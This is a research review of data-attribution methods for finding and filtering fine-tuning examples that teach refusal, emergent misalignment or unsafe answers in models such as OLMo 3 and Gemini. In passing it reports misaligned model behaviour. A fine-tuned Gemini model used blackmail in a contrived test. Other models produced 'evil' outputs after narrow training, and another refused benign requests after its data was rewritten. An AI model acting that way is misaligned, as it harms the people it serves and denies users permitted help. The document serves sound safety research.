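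| Method | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B, refusals added | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, refusals added | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.33 | – | – |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Representation similarity | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

LESS adjusts the training gradients for the Adam optimizer, then compares gradients by cosine similarity, without using a Hessian. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation for the 8-billion-parameter model. Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, did not depend on the fine-tuned model. It scored 0.83 without refusals and 0.82 with them.

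On JailbreakBench, one of the three datasets, EK-FAC scored a perfect 1.00 with both small models, although only 0.7% of the training examples were unsafe. The share was 8% in Li and colleagues' hardest mix, so dilution alone can't explain their result. Jiao and colleagues point out that JailbreakBench has a very regular structure, which probably made its examples easy to find.

Adding 100 refusals lowered EK-FAC's score on JailbreakBench to 0.37. A method that put every harmful request at the top, but couldn't distinguish compliance from refusal, would score about 70/170, or 0.41. EK-FAC's ranking seems to have depended more on the subject of the request than on the model's response. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would delete many refusals along with the unsafe answers.

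The choice of query also matters. The main results use written unsafe responses as queries. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia's own unsafe responses instead, EK-FAC's score on JailbreakBench fell from 1.00 to 0.007, the level of random guessing. One reason may be that the gradient of a response's log-probability averages exactly zero over responses sampled from the model. If the model gives no safe responses, selecting the unsafe ones leaves that average at zero. Li and colleagues describe tracing responses that the fine-tuned model gave to prompts, so their results may have the same problem.

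Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, instead argue that a long harmful answer consists mostly of harmless words, whose gradients obscure those of the few harmful ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also describes gradients with respect to the weights as too noisy, so it uses the model's internal activations and their gradients.

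### Retraining without the flagged examples

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether removing flagged examples made models safer. They removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, then did the same for Wildguard's top 30. They ran this test only in the setting without added refusals, and they did not retrain for EK-FAC or DataInf. The table shows the percentage of test responses to which a language model judge gave the worst safety rating.

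| Model and unsafe dataset | Nothing removed | Wildguard's 30 removed | LESS's 30 removed | Trained without unsafe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, ToxicChat | 9.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Pythia-1B, XSTest | 74.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Pythia-1B, JailbreakBench | 38.7 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ToxicChat | 17.3 | 17.3 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, XSTest | 68.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
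| Llama-3.2-1B, JailbreakBench | 52.7 | 49.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToxicChat | 40.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 86.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 56.0 |

LESS gave a safer model than Wildguard in all nine rows, although Wildguard was better at detection on average. We would expect this if some unsafe examples do much more damage than others and gradients help to find them.

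But the individual figures are noisy. In four rows, the model retrained after LESS's removals was safer than one that had seen no unsafe data, even though dozens of unsafe examples remained. For Pythia on JailbreakBench, LESS ranked the unsafe examples perfectly, so all 30 it removed were unsafe, yet harmful responses became more frequent. Each figure averages five rounds of responses, which doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. The XSTest figures are all even numbers, which would fit a test of only ten prompts, each answered five times.

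Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern with DABUF, which also uses the cosine similarity of gradients and no Hessian. They mixed 65 or 97 unsafe examples, along with over 100 refusals, into about 41,600 ordinary ones. They used a classifier and human reviewers to find a few unsafe training examples to use as queries, then removed the 100 highest-scoring examples and retrained. On XSTest, Wildguard detected unsafe data better, but filtering with DABUF produced a safer model.

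That dataset had only 65 unsafe examples, so at least 35 of the 100 removed examples were not among them. Removing those other examples may have contributed to the improvement. The test used 20 prompts, so one changed answer moves the result by five percentage points. A later version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, extends the approach from gradients to hidden states.

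The strongest retraining evidence for actual influence functions comes from *Concept Influence*. *Concept Influence* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or wrong answers to maths problems. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The study ranked the examples with EK-FAC and several other methods, then retrained the models without the most or least influential ones.

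In the main tests on Qwen, removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered an "evil" score assigned by another language model. Training on only the top 10–20% of the ranking could make the model more evil than training on everything. The queries were the fine-tuned model's own responses, but the study selected the worst ones, which may explain why they worked as queries here.

These results show that influence functions can rank examples usefully after a single epoch of fine-tuning. However, half of each dataset was bad, and influence functions had also done well on Li and colleagues' evenly mixed data. The study didn't compare the predicted and measured sizes of the change.

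### Filtering without gradients

*Concept Influence* also proposes a different measure of behaviour. In place of the probability of particular responses, it uses the model's activation along a direction v that represents a trait such as evil. If a is the activation vector at the chosen layer, J is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and L is the training loss, the influence score is, up to sign,

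(23) vᵀ J_test H⁻¹ J_trainᵀ ∇ₐL

The study replaces H, and then J_test J_trainᵀ, with the identity matrix, which leaves vᵀ∇ₐL. It then replaces ∇ₐL with the difference between the activations for the training response and for the model's own response. Dropping the activations for the model's own response leaves the Vector Filter, vᵀa, which only measures how strongly a training example activates the evil direction. The study calls these steps approximations, but the later ones are substitutions, and little guarantees that they preserve the ranking.

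The Vector Filter was about 20 times faster than influence functions and often competitive with them. It sometimes failed completely when the harm was indirect, as when fine-tuning on wrong maths answers made the model more evil in general conversation. Influence functions were more reliable in such cases, so gradients can carry information that similarity does not.

The most realistic test used OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, roughly 2–3% of which are toxic. *Concept Influence* fine-tuned the Qwen2-7B base model on the English conversations, ranked them by their estimated contribution to the evil trait, and trained new models on only the safest ones.

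| Training data | Evil score (out of 100) | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All English conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by the Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The Vector Filter gave the best trade-off. On very small subsets, Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though the difference was within the error bars. It was better beyond 10% of the data. The evil score rises with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement at 5% may come from the shorter training. Comparing methods at the same percentage avoids this problem.

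The Vector Filter can score the data on the base model before any fine-tuning, so its success can't depend on whether fine-tuning converged. That is an advantage for a developer who only wants cleaner data. But its scores don't measure how much a model would change if the developer retrained it without a given example.

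## Filtering refusal examples out of OLMo 3 training data and retraining

In most of those tests, researchers planted the harmful examples themselves, so they knew what to remove. Refusals are harder to isolate because developers mix them with maths, code and ordinary chat, and some of the other data may teach the same caution. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to filter refusals and six other behaviours out of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, retraining after each removal. OLMo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data. Filtering reduced refusals, but for most of the behaviours it worked no better than deleting examples at random.

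SFT is a sensible stage to filter because OLMo 3 seems to gain most of its safety there. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful prompts. After SFT, the version that reasons before answering gave unsafe answers to 8.9%. Preference training raised the rate, and reinforcement learning then brought it down to 7.6%. Google DeepMind found that Gemini models with only SFT after pretraining scored close to the production models on its safety tests.

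### A cheap version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee started from Ai2's mid-trained 7B checkpoint. Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training and concentrates on maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. The full SFT set has about 2.27 million examples, too many for repeated retraining. They dropped examples longer than 8,192 tokens and drew a 1% sample of about 25,000, keeping the category proportions. They trained a LoRA add-on of rank 64, which can change each weight matrix in at most 64 independent directions.

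Fine-tuning produced a rough assistant. It separated its reasoning cleanly from its answer in 98% of responses, up from 35% before fine-tuning. But only 49% of its responses counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 14.5% for the mid-training checkpoint and 98% for Ai2's released SFT model.

The seven behaviours were using bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests while redirecting the user. Each had 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

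They ranked all 25,000 examples for each behaviour by several methods. The influence function was EK-FAC, which they regarded as the best they could reasonably do with gradients. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to separate invented responses that strongly showed the behaviour from ones that strongly avoided it. They also measured how fine-tuning had shifted the activations on questions that elicit the behaviour, and looked for training examples with a similar shift. Finally, a language model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it from −5 to 5.

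The judge's prompt may have hurt its performance on some behaviours. The judge had instructions to ignore the topic and look for compliance, deference and hedging, whatever the target behaviour was, and these are reasonable clues for refusal but odd ones for bold formatting.

For each ranking, they removed the top 10% (2,500 examples) or 25% (6,250) and trained a new LoRA from the same mid-training checkpoint. They compared it with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random, which accounts for the effect of shorter training.

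### Refusal was the exception

When 10% of the training examples were removed, none of the methods beat random removal on most behaviours, and removing 25% didn't help much more. The clearest failure involved the phrase "your feelings are valid". About 0.2% of the training examples, or roughly 50, contained a version of it. Removing the 2,500 examples the methods had selected for this behaviour did not make the model use the phrase any less.

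Rosser and Lee also used the judge's ranking to remove progressively more data for one behaviour, presenting both sides. The behaviour declined, but it declined just as much when they removed data at random.

The probe seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also behaved like the mid-training checkpoint on every other behaviour, so the fine-tuning had apparently gone wrong. The same failure could reduce refusals, because a model that barely works as an assistant will decline few requests. A fall in refusals is therefore stronger evidence that the filtering worked if the model's other behaviour stays intact.

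Refusal fell by more than random removal could explain. The probe and the judge worked best, and the probe was much cheaper to run. Rosser and Lee plot each method's refusal score but don't state the scores in the text, so the order of the methods is clearer than the gaps between them. With 100 questions, a refusal rate near 50% would have a sampling error of about five percentage points, so small differences between methods would mean little.

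Refusal was easier to filter partly because few examples in the data contain it. About 4% of the prompts in the full SFT set come from safety datasets, which would be around 1,000 in the sample of 25,000, and not all of them call for a refusal. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) used an automatic grader on 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data and found only 210 where either OLMo's training response or Gemini's response was a refusal. At that rate, a sample of 25,000 would have about 500.

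A filter that removes 2,500 examples can delete all of the roughly 500 refusals even if four-fifths of what it removes is irrelevant. Removing the same number at random leaves about 450 refusals in the data. Refusals are also easy to recognise from their text, which helps a judge or a probe find them.

### Training without refusals, then adding them back

Rosser and Lee also trained the mid-training checkpoint on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the seven behaviours still appeared. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mix, and refusal did not increase.

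They then added to the coding data the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. This brought back refusals, which had been absent without these examples, and raised them above the level in the model trained on the full sample minus its top 10%. Together, these runs are good evidence that something in the selected examples causes refusal.

These results don't show that the ranking found the most important examples. The added quarter was large enough to hold every refusal in the sample and several thousand other documents. The natural comparison would be to add a random quarter to the coding data. That quarter would also contain about 125 refusals, which might be enough to restore much of the behaviour.

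### A control with known bad data

Rosser and Lee checked that their filtering methods worked at all before concluding that the behaviours were hard to filter. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. Training on this mix caused emergent misalignment, while training on the ordinary examples alone did not. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

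The table shows the share of misaligned answers after retraining. The last column is a simple benchmark, calculated by assuming that misalignment is proportional to the number of bad examples left, with random removal as the reference point.

| Removal method | Share of removed examples that were bad | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers | Expected if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 6,000 | 18.7% | – |
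| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC mostly identified the bad examples correctly, yet removing the examples it selected worked barely better than removing examples at random. Each figure comes from 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions, so the difference of 1.8 percentage points between the two methods is about one standard error and could easily be sampling noise.

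Part of the explanation is that 71% is only 21 points better than random choice, because half the dataset was bad. EK-FAC removed 1,230 more bad examples than random removal did but left 1,751 in place. The retrained model still learns from the examples that remain, and even a few can matter, since 20 harmful examples were enough to undo Llama-2's safety training.

The activation method left 191 more bad examples than EK-FAC but produced half as much misalignment, a gap of about four standard errors. Unless training varied a lot between runs, it matters which bad examples a method removes, as well as how many. EK-FAC may have removed examples that contributed little to misalignment, perhaps because ranking by gradients favours text that the model still fits poorly, though Rosser and Lee did not test this explanation.

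EK-FAC did better in the *Concept Influence* experiments, where half of each dataset was also bad. The difference could come from the models, the queries or the approximations, and a single control can't separate these.

The control is also an easy test for the judge. Financial advice differs from ordinary chat in subject as well as quality, so a filter that deleted everything about money would do nearly as well. Success here shows that the judge can find a distinct category of documents. Filtering refusals requires roughly the same ability, but removing a political lean requires a different one.

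### Behaviours that fine-tuning brings out

Rosser and Lee suggest that the mid-training checkpoint already contained most of these behaviours as part of one or more assistant personas. In their view, SFT brings out the persona and its behaviours, so almost any chat-like data could produce them, including coding problems. Their alternative explanation is that SFT teaches the behaviours through faint signals spread across all the data.

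They tested the idea by starting the mid-training checkpoint's reasoning with "Okay", the first word of many of its own reasoning traces, and separately by counting only responses that worked as assistant answers. Both changes moved the checkpoint's behaviour closer to the fine-tuned model's. The gap closed completely for some behaviours, but not for bold formatting, validating feelings or refusal. Starting with "Okay" did not increase refusals at all.

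In another test, both models continued responses from the released SFT model that had been cut off just before the behaviour appeared. The mid-training checkpoint's continuations showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validating feelings, which the paper concludes SFT did teach.

| Behaviour | After training on code alone | Gap left after the "Okay" and usable-answer checks | Filtering beat random removal |
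|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing and redirecting | No increase | Yes | Yes |
| Validating feelings | Weaker than after the full mix | Yes | No |
| Bold formatting | Weaker than after the full mix | Yes | No |
| The other four | Present | Little or none | No, apart from the failed fine-tune |

SFT seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, yet removing the top-ranked examples didn't get rid of the behaviour. This doesn't fit easily into a simple division between taught and elicited behaviours. A behaviour can evidently depend on fine-tuning without depending on a small, recognisable part of the data.

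The persona explanation is plausible because OLMo 3's mid-training data already include data from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 post-training project whose examples Ai2 reused in the OLMo 3 SFT set. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some tests on a checkpoint from before mid-training, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to act as a coherent assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better on this checkpoint, especially for validating feelings at 10%. Training on a narrow subject also fell further short of training on the full mix. Both changes are in the direction their explanation predicts, but they ran the new filtering tests on only two behaviours, neither of them refusal.

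If the explanation is right, the failure to beat random removal is weak evidence about the accuracy of influence functions. If all 25,000 examples pushed the model equally towards acting as an assistant, an exact influence function would give them the same score, and no ranking could do better than chance. A fairer test would compare the predicted and measured sizes of the change, but Rosser and Lee used the scores only to choose what to remove.

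### Objections from readers

Most surprisingly, the retrained model used bold text just as often after Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from its training data. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude's help reported that removing the markers from the right data did reduce bold text. The reader believed the original test had changed only the coding examples.

The same reader could not reproduce the figure for the model before fine-tuning. Originally, 29% of answers contained bold text before fine-tuning and 96% did after, but the reader, using a chat template, measured 69% before. If 69% is right, fine-tuning added much less bold formatting than the original figures suggest. The reader warned that the replication might differ in subtle ways, such as the choice of questions, and asked for the original code. Until someone runs a closer replication, the formatting result is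 weak support for the claim that these behaviours can't be filtered.

Another reader thought that the features that bring out a persona are spread across the text in ways people can't interpret, so no filter would catch them all. One of the researchers thought subtle differences in meaning that an expert could spot were a more likely cause, at least in a related experiment on hidden preferences. A better judge could remove subtle cues of meaning but might never find uninterpretable ones.

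According to another comment, OLMo's mid-training already contains a lot of data similar to its final SFT mix. The results may therefore not transfer well to models whose developers keep the stages more separate. They also cover only post-training data, so they don't show whether filtering pretraining data works.

### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind found a similar failure of filtering in Gemini. Its researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 OLMo prompts, using either OLMo's original training responses or new ones written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. After training on Gemini's responses, the model's outputs expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviors were largely absent after training on OLMo's responses.

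They then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. In the dataset with Gemini's responses, replacing only the responses to those 734 prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail showed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Deleting examples is a different test from replacing them. After deletion, the model can still learn a milder form of the behaviour from the remaining Gemini responses, with no examples of the opposite behaviour to counteract it. Replacement adds such examples. Google DeepMind argues that attribution methods usually simulate removing a few examples, which makes them poorly suited to behaviours that any sufficiently large part of the data can produce.

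Refusals also affected behavior on other subjects. One or both models had refused 89 of the prompts, all from the safety dataset WildGuardMix. Training on Gemini's responses to these prompts and OLMo's responses to all the others increased blackmail, even though the 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data. A developer who deletes or rewrites refusals should therefore test other behaviors as well as the refusal rate.

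Removing examples from a broad data mix can still improve safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) removed examples that its method linked to a loss of safety from Tülu 3's data, then trained Qwen 3 1.7B on the rest. An automated attack called GCG, which adds an optimised string to a harmful request, succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data, 52.0% after random removal and 47.3% after removal by a language model judge. The judge was little help in finding data that weakened safety, although it had been one of the best methods for finding refusals in OLMo's data, perhaps because examples that weaken safety can look harmless while refusals are easy to recognise.

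### Whether non-convergence explains the failures

Rosser and Lee did not report a gradient over the full training set, any measure of curvature, or a comparison of their EK-FAC scores with the PBRF, so their study cannot show that EK-FAC failed because training had not converged.

For most of the behaviours, non-convergence is unlikely to explain why influence functions failed. Probes and language model judges failed too, and neither method assumes that the model has reached a stationary point.

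Unfinished training is a more plausible explanation where EK-FAC did worse than the other methods, on refusal and in the control. The random removals in the control are a small hint that training was unfinished. Removing half the examples at random left the proportion of bad examples at one half, but misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9%. If training had reached a minimum, halving a large dataset at random should have moved that minimum only slightly. A shorter run from the same starting point would produce a weaker effect. But variation between runs, or the smaller variety of examples, could also explain the drop.

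The low share of usable answers, 49%, is even weaker evidence. It shows that the model had learned much less than Ai2's released version, which was trained on about a hundred times as much data. But a LoRA trained on a small sample could be close to a minimum of its own training loss and still be a poor assistant.

Ai2 trained the SFT model for two epochs, chose among learning rates by benchmark performance, and released a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. No training run ended at those averaged weights. Even if both checkpoints had been at stationary points, their average generally would not be, because the loss is not convex.

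Rosser and Lee could investigate the leftover gradient without retraining, because they have already scored the entire training sample and could compute the ratio in (7) for each behaviour. If the ratio were large for refusal, they could train for longer, recompute the scores and see whether EK-FAC then performed as well as the probe.

### Leaving out the whole safety mix

A developer who only wants to know what the safety data contribute can remove all of them and retrain, without ranking them. Ai2 did this for Tülu 3, released in 2024. An 8-billion-parameter model from that experiment, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data*, is public, so anyone can compare its refusals with those of the ordinary Tülu 3 SFT model.

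The two models would also make a good test of influence functions. Researchers could compute the influence scores of the safety examples at the ordinary model's final weights and check whether their sum predicts the measured difference in the log-probability of refusals. This would test the size of the predicted effect for the removal that developers care about most, without new training runs. With only one model trained each way, the measurement will include some noise, but removing a whole category of data should have an effect larger than that noise.

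For OLMo 3, Ai2 added data categories one at a time to a small base mix, rather than removing them, using OLMo 2 checkpoints. Adding safety data raised the average benchmark score from 39.2 to 40.9 for the reasoning version and lowered it from 29.0 to 27.0 for the ordinary chat version. None of these benchmarks measured refusals, so the scores show only the side effects of safety data.

Adding safety data can have large side effects. In the chat version, the score on a coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.0 when Ai2 added safety data. Adding instruction-following data lowered it almost as much, to 14.6, so the cause may be a change in the mix of examples more than anything specific to safety. Retraining without the safety data would include such shifts, but the PBRF would suppress many of them.

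## Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential refusal examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) also compared deleting top-ranked examples with deleting random ones. Unlike the OLMo 3 study, it tested doubling the weight of the selected examples and rewriting their responses. Deleting examples and doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, while rewriting their responses had large ones.

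### Four models and matched random selections

OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B were each fine-tuned for one epoch (500 updates) on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data. The main behaviour studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. The measure f was the average log-probability of written abstentions to 300 held-out questions. EK-FAC, fitted to the MLP layers, was used to estimate each training example's influence on f.

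They took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples from each ranking, with each set making up 2.5% of the data. The top-ranked examples should support abstention, such as one where the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and the response declines. The bottom-ranked examples should work against it, such as one where the user asks whether two musical works are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them anyway.

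Every run restarted from the same base model, with the same settings and data order, rather than continuing from an already trained model. Luo and colleagues also applied each change to the same number of randomly selected examples. They measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, as judged by a language model.

### Deletion and double weight

If the influence estimates are right, deleting the top-ranked examples should lower recall, and doubling their weight should raise it by about the same amount. The same changes to the bottom-ranked examples should have the opposite effects. But the effects of both changes were unstable during training. Neither change reliably did more than the same change to random examples, and in some runs abstention moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

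Luo and colleagues tried other weights, and selections of 800 and 3,200 examples, but the effect did not consistently increase with either the weight or the number selected. Deleting top-ranked examples sometimes even increased abstention. Similarly, in the OLMo 3 study, removing the top-ranked examples rarely worked better than removing random ones.

They repeated the experiment for safety refusal on OLMo2-7B, using refusals of 300 held-out harmful prompts as f. The table gives the scores on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and HarmBench, and higher scores mean safer.

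| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted effect on refusal | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Top-ranked deleted | Weaker | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Random deleted | Little change | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Bottom-ranked deleted | Stronger | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Top-ranked doubled | Stronger | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Random doubled | Little change | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Bottom-ranked doubled | Weaker | 0.784 | 0.863 |

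Deleting the top-ranked examples lowered both scores slightly, as predicted, but deleting random examples lowered them more. Random deletion also led to lower scores on the three other tests of harmful prompts. However, all five scores come from the same pair of trained models, so they are not independent.

Deleting the top-ranked examples gave the same scores on both tests as deleting the bottom-ranked ones. Doubling the weight of the top-ranked examples lowered both scores too. Half the difference between the doubling run and the deletion run estimates the linear effect of the examples' weight, because anything the two runs share cancels. The estimates are −0.0025 on WildJailbreak and −0.0045 on HarmBench, both tiny and in the wrong direction.

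The paper's table has no error bars. The HarmBench scores all correspond to whole numbers of safe responses out of 320, which suggests that each model was tested on 320 prompts. That would give each score a sampling error of about 0.02, and the model trained after random deletion would have given only six fewer safe responses than the one trained after deleting the top-ranked examples. The random rows also look like single runs, since an average over several selections would usually not land on a whole number of prompts. So the experiment doesn't establish that random deletion weakens refusal more, and any advantage of the ranking was too small to see with one run per condition.

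The safety queries may have made the ranking worse. One written refusal responds to a request for exploit code by saying that the model lacks the data to answer, which is closer to abstention than to a safety refusal. If many of the 300 refusals were like this, the ranking would have mixed the two behaviours.

### Rewriting the responses

For rewriting, Luo and colleagues kept the selected prompts but replaced the responses with abstentions or refusals from a pool of templates. Rewriting the top-ranked examples raised OLMo2-7B's abstention recall from 0.47 to 0.60, and rewriting the bottom-ranked ones raised it to 0.63. Rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.50. Larger selections generally had larger effects.

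The results for safety refusal were similar. Rewriting the top-ranked examples towards refusal improved the scores on all five harmful-prompt tests, while rewriting random examples had little effect. Replacing the responses in the top-ranked examples with statements of compliance made the model much less safe, although on WildJailbreak, doing the same to random examples reduced safety nearly as much.

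The score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, fell by about half. Luo and colleagues interpret this as the model refusing more benign requests. That is plausible, but the evidence is mixed, because rewriting towards compliance also lowered the XSTest score, and the score on WildJailbreak's benign prompts rose. The abstention results are clearer. The share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% after rewriting the top-ranked examples, and to 68% after rewriting the bottom-ranked ones.

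### Why rewriting does not test the removal estimate

Deleting an example z takes its gradient out of training. Rewriting takes out the same gradient and puts in the gradient of a new example z′, which has the same prompt but a different response. To first order, the changes in f are

(24) deletion: −I(z, f)/N

(25) rewriting: [I(z′, f) − I(z, f)]/N

The ranking uses only I(z, f), but the new example can easily have the larger effect (25). The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a stock refusal begins with a word that has a probability of 0.05, and the original response begins with one that has a probability of 0.9, the push on the refusal's first word is about ten times as large.

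Suppose the original example has an estimated influence of 1 and the rewritten one has an influence of 20. Deleting the original should then lower f by 1/N, and rewriting it should raise f by 19/N. If the original's true influence were −1, deleting it would instead raise f by 1/N, but rewriting it would still raise f, by 21/N. An error that gives the deletion prediction the wrong sign would therefore hardly show up in the rewriting experiment.

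Luo and colleagues make the same distinction and don't present rewriting as a test of the influence prediction. They recomputed the scores with the rewritten responses, holding the weights, the curvature and ∇f fixed. Scores rose in every group, and the bottom-ranked examples changed sign. Bayesian influence functions also favoured the rewritten responses throughout training.

Both ends of the ranking contain many questions that a model should probably decline, so rewriting the responses there teaches the model to abstain where it should. This would explain why the selected prompts worked better than random ones. Ranking by the absolute value of the score also worked well on OLMo2-1B. The rewriting results are therefore good evidence that influence scores find relevant prompts, but a prompt's relevance is not enough to predict the effect of removing it. The experiment compared EK-FAC with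 gradient dot products and several other rankings only for rewriting, so another method might have been better at choosing examples to delete.

### Noise between training runs

At least five things could explain the weak effects of deletion, and several could apply at once. Noise is the one to measure first, because enough of it would hide any real effect.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes rerunning the same fine-tuning recipe with new seeds, which changed only the initial LoRA weights and the data order. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. If the same ratio held for HarmBench here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The gap between the two deletions was 0.019. Reducing the training noise to half the size of that gap would take about 20 runs per condition.

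Fixing the data order removes some of this noise. But deleting the examples from the data file puts the batches about 12 steps ahead of the original schedule by the end of the epoch. Keeping the examples in the file but setting their weights to zero, as in the tests of MAGIC, would avoid this.

An experiment to isolate noise would repeat the unmodified run and each deletion with the same set of seeds, then subtract the results seed by seed. Vary and colleagues shared seeds across data subsets in their GPT-2 experiment, so any effect a seed had equally on every subset cancelled out. The experiment to isolate noise would also use several random selections. If deleting the top-ranked examples then clearly lowered refusal more than random deletion did, noise had been hiding the effect. Measuring f instead of counting refusals would also help. For models too large to retrain repeatedly, *Signal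 and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run instead, though this may miss some of what a new seed would change.

The rankings can also be noisy. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) computed exact derivatives for small language models learning arithmetic and found that rankings of individual blocks of text hardly correlated between runs with different seeds or settings. This seems a smaller problem for Luo and colleagues' EK-FAC rankings, because OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance, although both rankings could contain the same errors.

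### Redundancy among refusals

Deleting 1,600 examples may change little if thousands of others train the same behavior. A result in *Follow the Gradient* hints at this. Its filter removed about 40% of the examples from two of Tülu 3's safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, yet attacks on the retrained models succeeded less often. The filter also removed data that seemed to weaken safety, which could have masked any harm from losing useful examples. On Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell from 38% to 30% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, then returned to 39% when the share reached 40%, possibly because the larger removal took out too many useful examples.

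To test for redundancy, researchers could delete the same 1,600 refusals from two datasets, the full mix and a mix that contains no other refusals. If redundancy is the explanation, the deletion will have little effect in the full mix and a large effect in the other. Errors in the influence scores can't produce this difference, because the deleted examples are the same in both cases.

A related design varies the number of refusals from zero upwards. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes training a seven-billion-parameter model on ordinary data without refusals plus different amounts of WildJailbreak data. In *Tulu 3* (2024), removing all of the safety datasets changed the average safety score but left most other skills roughly the same.

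Experiments that remove a whole category of data also need a matched control. Lee and colleagues removed one type of arithmetic data at a time and compared each result with a random deletion of the same size, using three seeds per condition. Without worked examples, which had the same format as the test, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. It still solved 139 without code traces, perhaps because the other data taught the same operations.

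### A local slope and a full deletion

The influence function gives the slope of f at full weight, but deletion reduces the weight to zero. One result is the shortfall already seen in convex models, which *Rescaled Influence Functions* warns is especially likely when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples.

Linear estimates also become less accurate when training takes more steps or larger ones. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested their own unrolling method, AdamW-influence. They removed single examples from single updates, replayed the rest of the run and compared the measured effects with the method's estimates. For Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation between the two was 0.67 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ but 0.28 at 6 × 10⁻⁶. Luo and colleagues trained the OLMo models at 3 × 10⁻⁵, five times the higher of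 those rates, although learning rates aren't strictly comparable between models.

Lee and colleagues found a similar limit on training length. Exact derivatives over 100 steps predicted the results of retraining well for a 152-million-parameter model, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.86 to 0.99. For a smaller model, the score over 400 steps was −0.08, though the batch size had also changed. These models were trained from scratch, which is probably less linear than fine-tuning.

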